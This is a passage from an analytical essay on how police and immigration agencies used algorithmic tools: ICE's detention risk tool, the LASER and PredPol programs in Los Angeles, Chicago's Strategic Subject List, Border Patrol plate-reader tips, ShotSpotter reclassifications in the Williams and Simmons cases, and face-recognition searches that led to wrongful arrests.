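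Hellerstein has since ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that the order keeps the agency under monitoring until it complies. It is unclear whether ICE still uses the tool. The detention rate alone could not show whether it does, because officers could detain nearly everyone with or without a recommendation.

### Faithful relay of a policy

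ICE made the policy choice when it limited the answers the software could give. An officer could then enter every fact correctly, report exactly what the software returned, and still get a recommendation to detain without rewording a question, rerunning a test or hiding an unwelcome result. An audit comparing the officer's report with the software's output would show no discrepancy.

Changing a tool to carry out a policy is not wrong in itself. Kentucky's legislature also told judges what to do with risk scores, but did so in a public law. Evans and Koulish report that ICE kept the tool's results from detainees, their lawyers and the immigration judges who reviewed detention decisions. A judge who saw that the tool had rated someone a low danger and a low flight risk would at least have had reason to ask why ICE detained that person.

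The agency came closer to laundering discretion than the individual officers did. In *Velesaca*, the government defended its decisions as individual ones that a supervisor made "after using a computerized risk assessment tool". By then the tool could not recommend release for anyone, however low the risk. The officers may have believed they were assessing each person, and no single file would have shown them otherwise, since the tool had always recommended detention for some people. The absence of release recommendations became obvious only across many cases. Of 6,901 New York cases after June 5, 2017, Hausman found three recorded release recommendations, all on one day and all for people rated a high flight risk, and concluded they were data errors.

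## Police lists of predicted offenders in Los Angeles and Chicago

ICE headquarters decided what its tool could recommend, whereas in Los Angeles each police area scored the people it expected to commit violent crimes. Some areas chose the people first and calculated their scores afterwards. In Chicago, university researchers calculated a much larger set of scores for the police. Officers there could not adjust a score, but they could decide when to look at it and when to mention it.

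### How Los Angeles picked its "chronic offenders"

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) launched Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) in one of its 21 areas in September 2011 and had extended it to 16 by 2018. Its designers compared it to laser surgery on a tumor, because police would remove violent people from a neighborhood without disturbing everyone else. Its Chronic Offender Program dealt with individuals. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) compares the program's rules with what police did.

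Under the rules, analysts in each area read the daily arrest reports, investigative reports and field interview cards, looking for violence or guns. They then did a "work-up" on anyone who stood out, checking the person's history in police databases and adding up points. The 12 people with the most points went on the area's list if the commanding officer approved. Officers could then send them a letter, check for warrants or probation violations, or knock on their doors.

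From 2017, a person received 5 points for belonging to a gang, 5 for being on parole or probation, 5 for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years, and 5 for each incident involving a gun in the same period. Each "quality police contact" added 1 point. The department's documents did not define that phrase, but staff explained that it meant a field interview card describing an incident with a gun. The documents also did not specify which crimes were violent, whether possessing a gun counted as using one, what made someone a gang member, or what to do about arrests that prosecutors had dropped.

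Take an invented case, a man on probation whom police have arrested twice in the past year. Two analysts could score him very differently.

| Fact about the man | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|
| He is on probation | 5 | 5 |
| Police arrested him after a bar fight, but prosecutors dropped the case | 0 | 5 |
| Police arrested him as a passenger in a car that had a gun in it | 0 | 5 |
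| He spends time with gang members but denies belonging | 0 | 5 |
| Officers filled in six interview cards on him, one of which mentions a gun | 1 | 6 |
| **Total** | **6** | **26** |

About 59% of the people in the program's database had 25 points or fewer, so the loose reading would put this man above most of them. An analyst could honestly arrive at either total, but one who had already heard that he belonged on the list would have a reason to prefer 26, much like the pretrial officers in Virginia who tried different entries to see whether a recommendation changed.

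Police could also raise a person's score by stopping them. The department's guidance suggested that officers who saw a listed person might stop them and do a field interview. If an analyst counted the resulting card as a quality contact, a stop prompted by the list would help keep the person on it. Several people had 20 to 45 such contacts, but the database did not record when anyone joined the list, so it is impossible to tell how many came afterwards.

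Even if analysts counted points strictly, they could rank only the people who had received a work-up. If they worked up only the names that officers gave them, the top 12 would all be officers' choices. Each area also had to fill its 12 places whether or not it had 12 dangerous people. The inspector general advised the LAPD to stop requiring a minimum number.

### Names first, points afterwards

The inspector general's staff visited eight areas that had used LASER for more than two years. Five chose chronic offenders through verbal or other informal referrals from officers in the field. Three areas said they calculated points for these people anyway, to enter them in the database. Two areas did not use the points at all.

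Staff in the three areas that added points later said they had decided whom to list before calculating the points. It is less clear whether anyone gave the points as the reason for those decisions. The Los Angeles inspector general cites no case in which police used a score to defend a choice to a judge or to the person listed. Staff may just have been filling in a form.

However, the form evidently did not require a score. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points, apparently because some areas never calculated any. A zero shows that something other than points put the person on the list. The areas that filled in the form more fully left a more misleading record, because someone who was named by an officer and given 26 points later looks the same in the database as someone an analyst picked for having 26 points.

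In many cases, staff gave the inspector general "compelling reasons" for departing from the program's rules. Three areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crimes, which might make sense where burglary is the main local problem. Some areas did not share their lists with patrol officers, apparently because residents had objected to the program. Referrals can also be sensible, because an officer may know that a man has just left jail and is feuding with a neighbor, which a count of past arrests would not show.

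Even a good reason for naming someone does not justify attaching a score that played no part in the choice. The officer's actual reason would have been more useful, and the inspector general recommended that the database include it.

Informal selection also makes it harder to tell whether the lists contained the violent repeat offenders for whom the LAPD had designed the program. Of the 255 people whose detailed points survive, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrests involving a gun. These figures may understate some people's violent records, because the 2017 rules ignored arrests more than two years old and the earlier rules gave 5 points for a violent record of any length. The inspector general calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five, so a long record scored under the earlier rules would have looked like a single arrest. A closer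 check of 101 active cases still found people whose arrests were all for non-violent crimes, and others who were already in custody.

Being on the list seems to have had little direct effect on most people. Almost 30% of those in the database had no recorded follow-up, and when officers went looking for someone, they failed to find them about 70% of the time. About a third of the 2,250 follow-up entries described arrests, and another 14% described traffic or pedestrian stops. In most of these cases, the inspector general could not tell whether the list had led to the arrest or stop or someone had merely recorded it in the database.

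The LAPD's standard bulletin about a listed person warned officers that they needed additional facts to justify a stop or an arrest. One area's bulletins instead told officers to stop the person, and later versions told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". An officer who followed that instruction would have decided on the stop first and then looked for a legal reason. The inspector general does not say how many officers did this.

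The department suspended the Chronic Offender Program in August 2018, while the commission was looking into it, and ended LASER in 2019.

### Time spent in predicted places

The LAPD also tried to predict where crime would happen. PredPol, a commercial program, used ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes. It marked small boxes on a map where someone was likely to steal or break into a car in the next 12 hours. It used no information about individuals. Officers were supposed to drive to these areas when they had no calls to answer.

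PredPol's predictions had better support than the list of chronic offenders. In a field experiment, crime was almost twice as likely in the places PredPol chose as in those the department's analysts chose. Patrols in PredPol's locations reduced expected crime by 7.4%, about twice as much as patrols in the analysts' locations. Some of the researchers had developed the software.

In January 2019, police cars made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most officers were probably just driving through. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police facility. An officer could cite a box to explain a stop made for some other reason, but only about 8% of visits lasted more than five minutes, which limits how often this could have happened. Nobody could check, because the data did not connect the boxes to particular stops.

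LASER had its own zones, which analysts drew around clusters of gun crime and local commanders could redraw. In 2018, the department recorded 138,498 hours of police presence in these zones, but 51% of that time came from cars that were not in service. Three zones included police facilities, so the system counted cars parked there as patrolling. Discretionary activity such as stops and extra patrols took up about 30 minutes per zone per day.

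These errors made the effort behind the predictions look greater than it was. For PredPol, the totals also depended on which system was used. One recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area's boxes over a year, and the other recorded 901. A commander who wanted to show that officers were following the predictions could have chosen the larger number, although there is no evidence that anyone did.

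### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was meant to predict who would shoot someone or be shot. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built it with federal money. The first version, released to police commanders in March 2013, gave people higher scores if someone they had been arrested with, or someone arrested with that person, had later been murdered.

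The list was supposed to contain the 20 highest-scoring people in each police district, plus everyone with the maximum score. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) explains that staff at police headquarters checked the names against their own intelligence and changed who appeared, so the final 426 were not simply the highest scorers. There may have been good reasons for each change, but a commander who received the list could easily have thought the computer had chosen everyone on it.

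Headquarters gave commanders little guidance on what to do with the names, and most told their officers to contact the people listed. Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 with similar people who were not on the list. Those on it were no less likely to be shot or murdered over the following year, but they were 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. This estimate is based on only nine arrests among the listed people and five in the matched group. Police told the researchers that after a shooting, they looked at people on the list as possible suspects. This may have helped them catch the right people, but it also means the arrests were not an independent test of the prediction.

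Later versions scored everyone whom Chicago police had arrested in the previous four years, even if only once for a minor offense, but did not score gunshot victims with no arrests. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) counts 399,412 people with a score as of July 2018.

The public heard that the department recalculated the scores every day, as Posadas (2017) wrote in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the research group Upturn. But the inspector general found that the scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019. People first arrested in 2017 had no score, and those who had stayed out of trouble since 2016 kept their old ones. Posadas also found that age explained about 89% of the variation in scores, with younger people scoring higher, so the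 unchanged scores became less accurate as people aged. By January 2019, a 24-year-old still had the score of someone aged 21 or 22.

Some senior officers also misunderstood what having a score meant. One district commander thought about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and a district intelligence officer thought all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3% of people with scores were confirmed gang members. These two officers would have seen any score as good evidence that a person was in a gang. Two commanders told the inspector general they knew of no formal training on the scores.

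From March 2015, police mentioned the scores in the narrative section of arrest reports. Posadas reports that officers had been told not to do this, so practice may have differed from policy. Officers wrote these reports after the arrest, and a high score could make the arrest look better founded than it was. However, officers also noted when someone had no score, which suggests that they recorded scores routinely rather than to support the arrest. The larger risk was probably that the scores would influence people who read the reports. Prosecutors and other agencies could see the scores, and staff at outside agencies told the inspector general that they had received no guidelines on how to use them.

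### Were most victims on the list?

In 2016, Chicago's police said that the list was identifying the right people. They said that more than 70% of the people shot so far that year were on it, as were more than 80% of those arrested for shootings, according to *Armed with data, Chicago police try to predict who may shoot*, a New York Times report reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Eddie Johnson, the police superintendent, said that about 1,400 people were responsible for much of the violence and that all of them were on the list.

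These figures could easily be read to mean that 1,400 people accounted for most of the shootings. The *Chicago Tribune*'s editorial board came close to that reading in May, after Johnson gave similar figures for a single weekend. In an editorial quoted in *More on CPD’s “strategic subject list”* (Miller, 2016), the board wrote of a "finite group of known individuals" on whom the justice system could focus, and explained that Johnson's group, then about 1,300 people, had scores in the "upper 200s or higher".

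After a legal fight with the *Chicago Sun-Times*, the police released the full list, with scores for 398,684 people but no names. Posadas found that 287,404 of them, or 72%, scored above 250, the level at which the department said people came to its attention. *The New York Times* calculated that the 1,400 people with the highest scores, 429 and up, were involved in less than 20% of the city's gun violence in 2016.

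The share of victims who appear on a list depends heavily on the list's length. The table uses the police claim, the New York Times finding as quoted by Posadas, and figures from Saunders and colleagues.

| Group | People in it | Share of shootings or victims |
|---|---|---|
| First edited list, 2013 | 426 | 0.7% of murder victims (3 of 405) |
| Highest scores, 429 and up | about 1,400 | under 20% of gun violence in 2016 |
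| Everyone with a score | about 399,000 | over 70% of people shot in early 2016, according to police |
| Everyone with an arrest record in 2013 | about 873,000 | 79% of murder victims had a criminal history |

If 79% of murder victims already had a criminal history, as the last row shows, a list of everyone ever arrested in the city would produce a figure much like Johnson's without an algorithm. The comparison is rough because the 79% covers murders in 2013 and 2014, while Johnson's figure covers all shootings in early 2016.

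Being on the full list was associated with a higher risk of being shot. Chicago had about 2.7 million residents, so the list covered about 15% of them. If 70% of people who were shot were on it, compared with about 15% of everyone else, the likelihood ratio is roughly 4.7. But few people are shot in any one year. If 4,000 were shot and 2,800 of them were on the list, those victims would make up 0.7% of the people listed, so an officer who treated a random person on the list as a future victim would be wrong more than 99% of the time.

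The list's results are more impressive for the small group at the top. If 1,400 people, about 0.05% of the city, were involved in even 10% of its gun violence, their risk was very high. The list's designers reported that 29% of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. This is a much better measure than Johnson's because it tracks what happened to a small group after they were listed.

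The order of scoring and shooting matters because a shooting could raise a person's score. The model counted past gunshot injuries, and according to the City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List*, the released scores used arrest data up to July 31, 2016. Some of the 2016 shootings in the New York Times comparison may therefore have contributed to the scores that seemed to predict them. The police figure for suspects has a similar weakness. Everyone arrested received a score at the next update, so an arrest for a shooting could put the suspect on the list. The police did not say whether they had counted only people who were on it beforehand.

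The police also said that 117 of 140 people arrested in a drug and gang raid were on the list. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil objected to this kind of evidence in *Chicago's "Heat List" predicts arrests, doesn't protect people or deter crime* (2016), a post on her blog, mathbabe. If police arrest people because they are on a list, the share of arrestees on the list measures what the police did, not how accurate the list is. If the police chose their targets for other reasons, the share would still be high, because people targeted in drug and gang raids have often been arrested before.

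### A score for almost any suspicion

A list this broad could support many decisions made without it. Chris Mallette, who ran the program of home visits to people at risk of violence, told Chicago magazine that the score was only part of how the program chose whom to visit, but that everyone it talked to had a "decent or high" one. Those scores are weak evidence that the program chose well, because 72% of the people on the full list scored above 250, and the share was even higher among young people.

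A patrol officer could also use the scores to support a decision he had already made. All sworn officers could see the scores, whether or not they needed them for their work, and the department did not monitor who looked at them or why. An officer who had decided to stop a young man with an arrest record would probably find a high score if he checked. He could then mention the score, or leave it out if it was low.

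No one knows how often officers in either city decided to stop someone first and used a score to justify it later. The number of such stops could be close to zero or very large. Measuring it would require comparing when an officer first saw a person's score with when the officer decided to stop them, and counting the cases in which an officer looked up a score and then did nothing. Los Angeles did not record when or why people joined its list. Chicago did not monitor lookups, and a score in an arrest report does not show whether the officer saw it before or after the arrest. It is easier to prove that areas in Los Angeles added points after choosing people, because staff there described doing it.

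Chicago retired its model in November 2019. When the police announced that August that they planned to retire it, they still had not obtained the algorithm from the researchers and could not have calculated a score themselves.

### Tips that stay out of the police report

Federal immigration and border agencies have since adopted prediction too. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) describes a US Border Patrol program that records license plates across much of the country and uses an algorithm to flag cars for unusual routes or short trips to the border region. Agents may then ask local police to stop a flagged car, and the police find a traffic violation to justify the stop. Officers call these "whisper" or "wall" stops because they conceal the Border Patrol's tip.

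These stops reverse the usual order, because the machine's output may come first and the officer then gives a human reason, such as speeding, that had little to do with the decision. This misleads a judge just as much, since the judge cannot question an algorithm that nobody has mentioned.

In some cases, it is also unclear whether the algorithm or an agent first singled out the driver. Group chats obtained by Tau and Burke show Border Patrol agents and Texas deputies trading tips based on little more than a quick trip to the border and back. A former official compared the system to a more sophisticated version of the hunches agents once developed in the field. An agent with a hunch could search a driver's travel records until something seemed odd, and the resulting request to local police might look the same as one prompted by the algorithm.

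In 2022, sheriff's deputies near San Antonio stopped Alek Schott after the Border Patrol noticed his overnight business trip. They kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. After the search, Joel Babb, the deputy who made the stop, said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing. Babb later testified that in Texas "there's thousands of things you can stop a vehicle for". A former agent in California claimed that the program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for, while a former official elsewhere knew of no successes from travel patterns alone. Neither claim can be checked without a count of all the stops.

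Other tools give officers a score or a tip that they may not be able to explain. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, software that ICE uses to map possible deportation targets and assign confidence scores to their addresses. An ICE officer testified in an Oregon case that a raid had followed an ELITE lead, and said he did not know what data the tool's recommendations came from. Border Patrol units also analyze Americans' financial activity and pass tips to local police, according to a 404 Media investigation quoted in Techdirt's *predictive policing*. The police then stop drivers they do not suspect of any particular crime.

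ICE's use of ELITE became public because the officer had to testify about the raid. The Border Patrol has tried to avoid such testimony about its plate readers. Former officials told Tau and Burke that the agency tried to keep the program out of police reports and court documents, and had even proposed dropping charges rather than reveal where the cameras were and how it used them.

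## Gunshot alerts reclassified by human analysts

Evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire in more than 140 US cities, often appears in court. The system's maker, ShotSpotter Inc., which renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023, says its experts have testified in 250 cases. The people who decide whether a noise was a gunshot work for the company, not the police, but police can ask them to listen again.

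### From a noise to an alert

ShotSpotter's microphones hang on utility poles and light posts and record continuously. When one picks up a loud, sudden sound, it sends the exact time to a central server. Sound travels about 343 meters per second, so if one microphone picks up a bang half a second before another, the source was about 170 meters closer to the first. All the places that fit this difference lie on a curve. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the bang should have come from where the two cross, though echoes off buildings can distort the times.

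According to the Delaware Superior Court in *ShotSpotter Inc. v. VICE Media, LLC* (2022), the company's software filters out noises that are probably fireworks or helicopters and passes the rest to human reviewers, who play the audio and decide whether it was gunfire. Police receive coordinates and a street address, typically within 45 to 60 seconds. If a case goes to court, an analyst can also study the recording at length and prepare a "Detailed Forensic Report". The company told IPVM, for *Shotspotter vs Vice On Altering Evidence Allegations*, that a live alert may miss shots that the forensic analysis would include.

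### What reviewers may override

The Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech* describes the company's 19-page guidance for reviewers, which a former police officer wrote in 2021. The company argued in court for more than a year that the guidance was a trade secret. Reviewers were to consider whether a sound had the rhythm of gunfire, whether its pattern looked like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether there was "100% certainty of gunfire in reviewer's mind". They could also consider the algorithm's confidence. If the audio was compelling enough, they could let it outweigh everything else.

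The company said in 2021 that reviewers disagreed with the algorithm about 10% of the time. That figure combines noises they upgraded to gunfire with noises they dismissed, so it does not show which way they lean, though a section titled "Adopting a New York State of Mind" gives some indication. New York's police had asked the company not to send alerts for "probable gunfire", so reviewers had to choose between gunfire and not gunfire. Police would therefore receive the same alert whether a reviewer was 60% sure or certain.

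Analysts can reasonably lean toward classifying a sound as gunfire when the only question is whether to send a patrol car. If a missed shooting is nine times as bad as a wasted trip, police should go whenever the chance of gunfire is above 10%. But a jury may hear about the same classification, and it needs far more certainty.

In June 2022, the company stopped showing reviewers the algorithm's confidence rating. This makes their judgment more independent of the machine's, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence. It is less clear whether reviewers improve accuracy. The company cites its own review of millions of incidents and a 97% accuracy rate, which was checked by a firm it had commissioned. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist, told the Associated Press that the company should test whether the system does better with reviewers than without them. Morrison had worked on a study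 in which every human listener was worse than software at identifying voices, which is a different task from recognizing gunshots.

### Michael Williams and the street address

On May 31, 2020, someone shot 25-year-old Safarian Herring in Michael Williams's car in Chicago. Prosecutors charged Williams with murder on the theory that he had fired inside the car. ShotSpotter's algorithm had classified a noise that night as a firecracker, with 98% confidence, but a reviewer had quickly relabeled it a gunshot.

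In July 2021, Vice reported that another analyst had changed the alert's coordinates, months after it was issued, to a place near where a camera had recorded Williams's car. The article presented this as part of a pattern of ShotSpotter modifying alerts at the request of police, some of whom seemed to want evidence for their version of events. The accusation looked plausible because the first alert had given a street address about a mile away.

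The company replied that the coordinates had stayed almost the same, and told IPVM that those in the two reports were about 23 meters apart. They fell inside Jackson Park, whose single official address is about a mile from the intersection where the sensors had placed the sound. The software had converted the coordinates to that address, and an engineer later corrected the address.

Several publications checked the documents and changed their stories. ShotSpotter's *Motion for Leave to File Surreply in Further Opposition* (2022), filed in its defamation suit against Vice, lists the corrections. The Associated Press, which had also reported the change of address, clarified that the maps and coordinates in both reports "remained around the same intersection". The *UIC Law Review* and The Register published similar corrections, Hot Hardware retracted its article, and the *Daily Mail* removed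 "fabricated AI evidence" from a headline.

The difference between "coordinates" and "address" changes the gist of Vice's reporting, though Vice's lawyer argued otherwise, because new coordinates would have changed what the sensors had found, while a new address only described the same place correctly. The company also says that Williams himself placed the gunfire at that intersection, in which case police had little to gain from moving it. The court dismissed the company's $300 million suit in June 2022, and the judge remarked that "Sloppy reporting does not establish recklessness". Security Sales & Integration reports in *Vice Media Walks Back Claims of ShotSpotter Altering Evidence* that Vice later corrected its article.

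The change from firecracker to gunshot is also poor evidence of police influence. The company says the reviewer made the change within a minute, before police received the alert. The reviewer may have been wrong, but could hardly have been trying to help convict a man police arrested three months later.

### Evidence for the wrong theory

Williams's lawyers asked for a hearing on whether other scientists accepted ShotSpotter's methods, and prosecutors withdrew the evidence. Vice suggested they did so to avoid the hearing. SoundThinking (2026) says they did so because it had told them its system "is not designed to detect gunfire within an enclosed vehicle". Both explanations may be true, and the company also had an interest in avoiding a public test of its methods.

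If the company is right about closed cars, the alert was evidence against the prosecution's claim that the shot was fired inside the car. If, for example, the system detects 80% of shots fired outdoors and 10% of those fired inside a closed car, an alert is one-eighth as likely when the shot comes from inside. Someone who thought the two locations equally likely before the alert should then put the chance that the shot was fired inside the car at about 11%.

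Investigators' use of the output was therefore a more serious problem in this case than any change to it. According to a lawsuit Williams later filed against the city, reported by Insurance Journal, an investigative summary from the case carried a warning that it "should only be used for initial investigative purposes". Williams accused officers of "tunnel vision" and of ignoring other leads, including reports that someone had previously shot at Herring at a bus stop. He also alleged that police never found a motive, a witness to the shooting or a weapon. SoundThinking counters that the arrest report did not mention ShotSpotter. If so, police may have settled on Williams for other reasons and brought in the alert afterwards, but the omission alone does not prove that.

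Williams spent nearly a year in jail before a judge dismissed the murder charge for insufficient evidence at the prosecutors' request. Chicago settled his lawsuit in March 2026. The company was not a defendant.

### Silvon Simmons and the fifth shot

In the Simmons case, ShotSpotter changed both the label and the number of shots after hearing from police. On the night of April 1, 2016, Joseph Ferrigno, a police officer in Rochester, New York, followed a Chevrolet that he associated with a wanted man. A passenger named Silvon Simmons, who was not the wanted man, got out and ran. Ferrigno fired four shots, and three hit Simmons. Ferrigno said that Simmons had shot first, but Simmons said he had no gun. A fifth gunshot just before those four would support Ferrigno's account.

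The U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York, in *Simmons v. Ferrigno, II et al* (2023), traces how the record changed.

| When | Label | Number of shots | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 9:09 p.m., April 1 | Helicopter | 3 | The system sent police no alert |
| Shortly before 1 a.m., April 2 | Multiple gunshots | 4 | Police had asked the company to check for more shots |
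| Overnight | Multiple gunshots | 4, with another in the notes | An analyst had listened to a longer recording |
| April 8 | Multiple gunshots | 5 | Another employee had written the forensic report |

Mark Wiater of the Rochester police asked whether someone could "listen to a longer portion for additional shots". The analyst, Robert Bresler, changed the label and gave "per customer" as the reason. In the longer recording, he heard a noise about two seconds before the four shots already counted and judged it to be a gunshot. He recorded the fifth shot in his notes but left the official count at four. Anyone who looked only at the count would have thought the fifth shot first appeared a week later, when Paul Greene wrote the forensic report.

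Wiater's request was reasonable, since the software had mistaken an officer's gunfire for a helicopter. A search that found only four shots would also have helped Simmons, if someone had reported it. But Bresler could tell from the wording what police hoped to hear, much as Fox's prompt invited ChatGPT to answer "yes". According to Simmons, Bresler also knew that the shooting involved an officer. Robert Maher, a gunshot acoustics expert, told the Associated Press that a recording is sometimes just a series of pings and "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

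However, Wiater never answered when Bresler asked, "How many shots at this location?", apparently about this shooting. Bresler also did not know who was supposed to have fired first. He could have guessed that police wanted a higher shot count, but not that they needed exactly one more shot, fired before the others.

Coincidence is also a weak explanation for the extra noise. If a street produces a sharp noise every ten minutes on average, the chance that one falls in the two seconds before a burst of gunfire is about 0.3%. The chance rises to about 10% for the full minute before, so the coincidence is less striking if Bresler would have counted a noise anywhere in a long recording. A chase also makes noises, such as a slamming car door, that would tend to come just before the shots.

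### What the courts decided

Simmons spent 18 months in jail awaiting trial. In October 2017, a jury acquitted him of attempted murder and two other charges but convicted him of possessing a loaded gun. Police had found a gun a few feet from where he lay, but the DNA on it was not his. The following February, the trial judge threw out the conviction, concluding that the jury should not have heard the recording or Greene's testimony that the noises were gunshots. Greene had testified as an expert without a prior hearing, and the defense had not received records it had subpoenaed. Prosecutors said that without the ShotSpotter evidence they could not prove Simmons had a loaded gun, and the judge dismissed the case.

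Simmons had sued the officers, the city and the company in March 2017, before his criminal trial, alleging that they had conspired to invent the first shot. In 2023, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of New York dismissed the claims against the company because Simmons had no evidence of fabrication and had shown, at most, that the company was mistaken about the first noise. The judge thought Wiater's failure to answer Bresler's question tended to count against a conspiracy.

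Before the officers' trial in April 2024, the judge noted in *Simmons v. Ferrigno, II et al* (2024) that no one disputed the existence of five sounds, only the source of the first. He let the jury hear the sounds but barred Greene from giving an expert opinion on whether they were gunshots. The jury found for the officers on every claim, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the verdict in *Simmons v. Ferrigno* (2025).

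The appeal judges held that a jury could reasonably hear the recordings and decide for itself what the first noise was. They did not rule that ShotSpotter had classified it correctly, although *Court to ShotSpotter Critics*, by SoundThinking's chief executive, Clark, and a colleague, Dooher, presented the ruling as proof that the critics were wrong. The two juries' verdicts are compatible because prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that Simmons fired, while in the civil case Simmons had to prove his claims.

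### Correction, reanalysis and alteration

Vice headlined the article "Police Are Telling ShotSpotter to Alter Evidence from Gunshot-Detecting AI". One of its editors went further, claiming in a since-deleted tweet that police regularly asked the company to "fabricate gunshots from thin air". This coverage did not distinguish between routine corrections by the company's staff, reanalysis requested by police, and deliberate changes to fit a theory of the crime.

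The records in the Williams case show only routine corrections. A reviewer disagreed with the software before police were involved, and an engineer later fixed an address without moving the location. In Simmons and *United States v. Godinez*, ShotSpotter reanalyzed an alert at the request of police. The Delaware Superior Court notes that in Godinez, ShotSpotter initially located a couple of shots and found five more after conferring with Chicago police.

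The Williams and Simmons records do not show that anyone deliberately altered evidence to fit a theory. The Simmons ruling does not exclude cueing, however, because the court was looking for deliberate falsification. An analyst who sincerely hears a gunshot after police ask for one has not fabricated anything, just as von Osten did not fake his horse's answers.

A defense lawyer or auditor would need the machine's original label, with its confidence score and timestamp, and a log of who made each later edit, when and why. Without the original label, a jury could not know that the software had first labeled the sound a helicopter. If a change came before any contact with police, as in Williams's case, police did not prompt it. The words "per customer" in the Simmons log suggest that police did prompt that change, but only the messages between Wiater and Bresler show what the analyst had and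 had not been told.

Finally, they would need the audio as the sensors first recorded it, including the parts that nobody sent to police. ShotSpotter gives each file an MD5 tag, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if the contents do. The system creates this tag only when someone downloads the file, so a matching tag doesn't show that the file was unchanged before then. The company's expert could not examine the original file in the Simmons case. New analysts who knew nothing about the case could count the shots in the original. If they also heard five, Wiater's request would matter much less.

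Defendants cannot count on getting ShotSpotter's records. The Cook County public defender's office said it had subpoenaed the company behind ShotSpotter several times for manuals and scientific protocols and received only a 19-page guidance document. Brendan Max, the office's head of forensic science, argues in *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023) that courts should not admit ShotSpotter evidence until independent scientists have established its error rates. In *People v Gutierrez* (2023), a case before the New York Supreme Court, Bronx County, a judge had told prosecutors in March 2022 to find out what ShotSpotter records existed and share them with the defense, but they did not do so until September. A defendant in another New York case cited *Gutierrez* to demand 17 ShotSpotter items, but the judge said in a ruling published by the New York State Unified Court System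 that the earlier decision did not make everything the company held available to the defense.

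## Face recognition matches that leave no trace in police reports

When police find a suspect through face recognition, they often leave the search out of their reports, so the defendant may never learn that a software match led police to them. ShotSpotter evidence, by contrast, is identified by name in court.

### From a blurry photo to a name

A face search starts with a *probe*, a photo of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software turns the face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of faces in a database, and returns a list of candidates, usually ranked by similarity score. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026), writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court, cites the biometrics expert Michael King for the point that these scores measure resemblance as one particular program calculates it, and do not give the usual kind of statistical confidence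 that two photos show the same person. Police may also set a low score threshold so that the list is always full.

An examiner then picks one candidate or none. Jennifer Coulson of the Michigan State Police described this step in *Deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2023). In March 2019, she ran a search to help Detroit police find a man who had stolen watches from a Shinola store. Two algorithms each returned 243 photos or none, and a search of an FBI database returned 50 or none, so one probe photo could produce 536 results. Coulson said the right person was usually in the top 25 when the probe photo was clear, but she typically looked at up to 150 when it was poor. She wrote up her comparisons only when they produced a lead.

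Coulson picked Robert Williams, who was innocent. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) quotes her testimony: "I loved his facial hair growth pattern." But the software had already selected the photos for their resemblance to the thief, so the similarities she found added little evidence. The order of the list may also matter. The Post describes a 2012 study in which fingerprint examiners were more likely to make a false match with prints near the top of a computer's list.

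### Celebrities and sketches as probes

Operators can also influence the candidate list by choosing or editing the probe photo. In 2019, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University's law school documented a New York police search for a man suspected of stealing beer. Garvie (2019) told Congress in *Statement of Clare Garvie* that the suspect's own photo produced no useful candidates, but detectives thought he looked like the actor Woody Harrelson. They searched with clear pictures of Harrelson they had found online and, from the results, picked out a man they believed was the thief. Officers arrested him for petit larceny, according to Georgetown Law's *Clare Garvie (L’15) of the Center on Privacy & Technology*.

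This is cueing through the input, because the software ranked people by how much they looked like Harrelson, and only the detectives' impression connected Harrelson to the thief. Garvie's report, Georgetown Law's *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, also found that analysts sometimes searched with forensic sketches, which usually fail. Community Resource Hub's summary of the report, also titled *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, adds photos with social media filters and computer-generated facial features.

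Some departments have since tightened their rules. Coulson said in 2023 that Michigan's examiners could alter a probe but typically did not. Detroit's current policy allows edits, but the examiner must show the original and edited versions and list every change. The policy also requires reasonable suspicion that the person in the probe had a role in the crime, which rules out using a photo of a celebrity lookalike such as Woody Harrelson.

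### Three comparisons with one photo

Detroit detective Donald Bussa put Williams's driver's license photo in a lineup with five others. The witness was a security consultant for Shinola who had not been in the store that day and had only watched the video. According to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed on Williams's behalf, police had told her that their lead came from face recognition. She compared the six photos with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and picked Williams.

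The software, a trained examiner and a witness had all pointed to the same man after comparing his face with the same poor footage. If the footage was misleading, it could have led all three to the same mistake.

Bussa then requested an arrest warrant. The request mentioned the face recognition "hit", but the complaint alleges that it left out that the witness had never seen the thief in person and that the search had matched an expired license photo of Williams but not his current one. If Williams had been the thief, a search that found his old photo would often have found the newer one too, so the missing match was evidence in his favor. Police arrested him in front of his family in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. Detroit later settled without admitting liability. Its former police chief had called the investigation "sloppy", which suggests carelessness more than an intent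 to mislead the magistrate.

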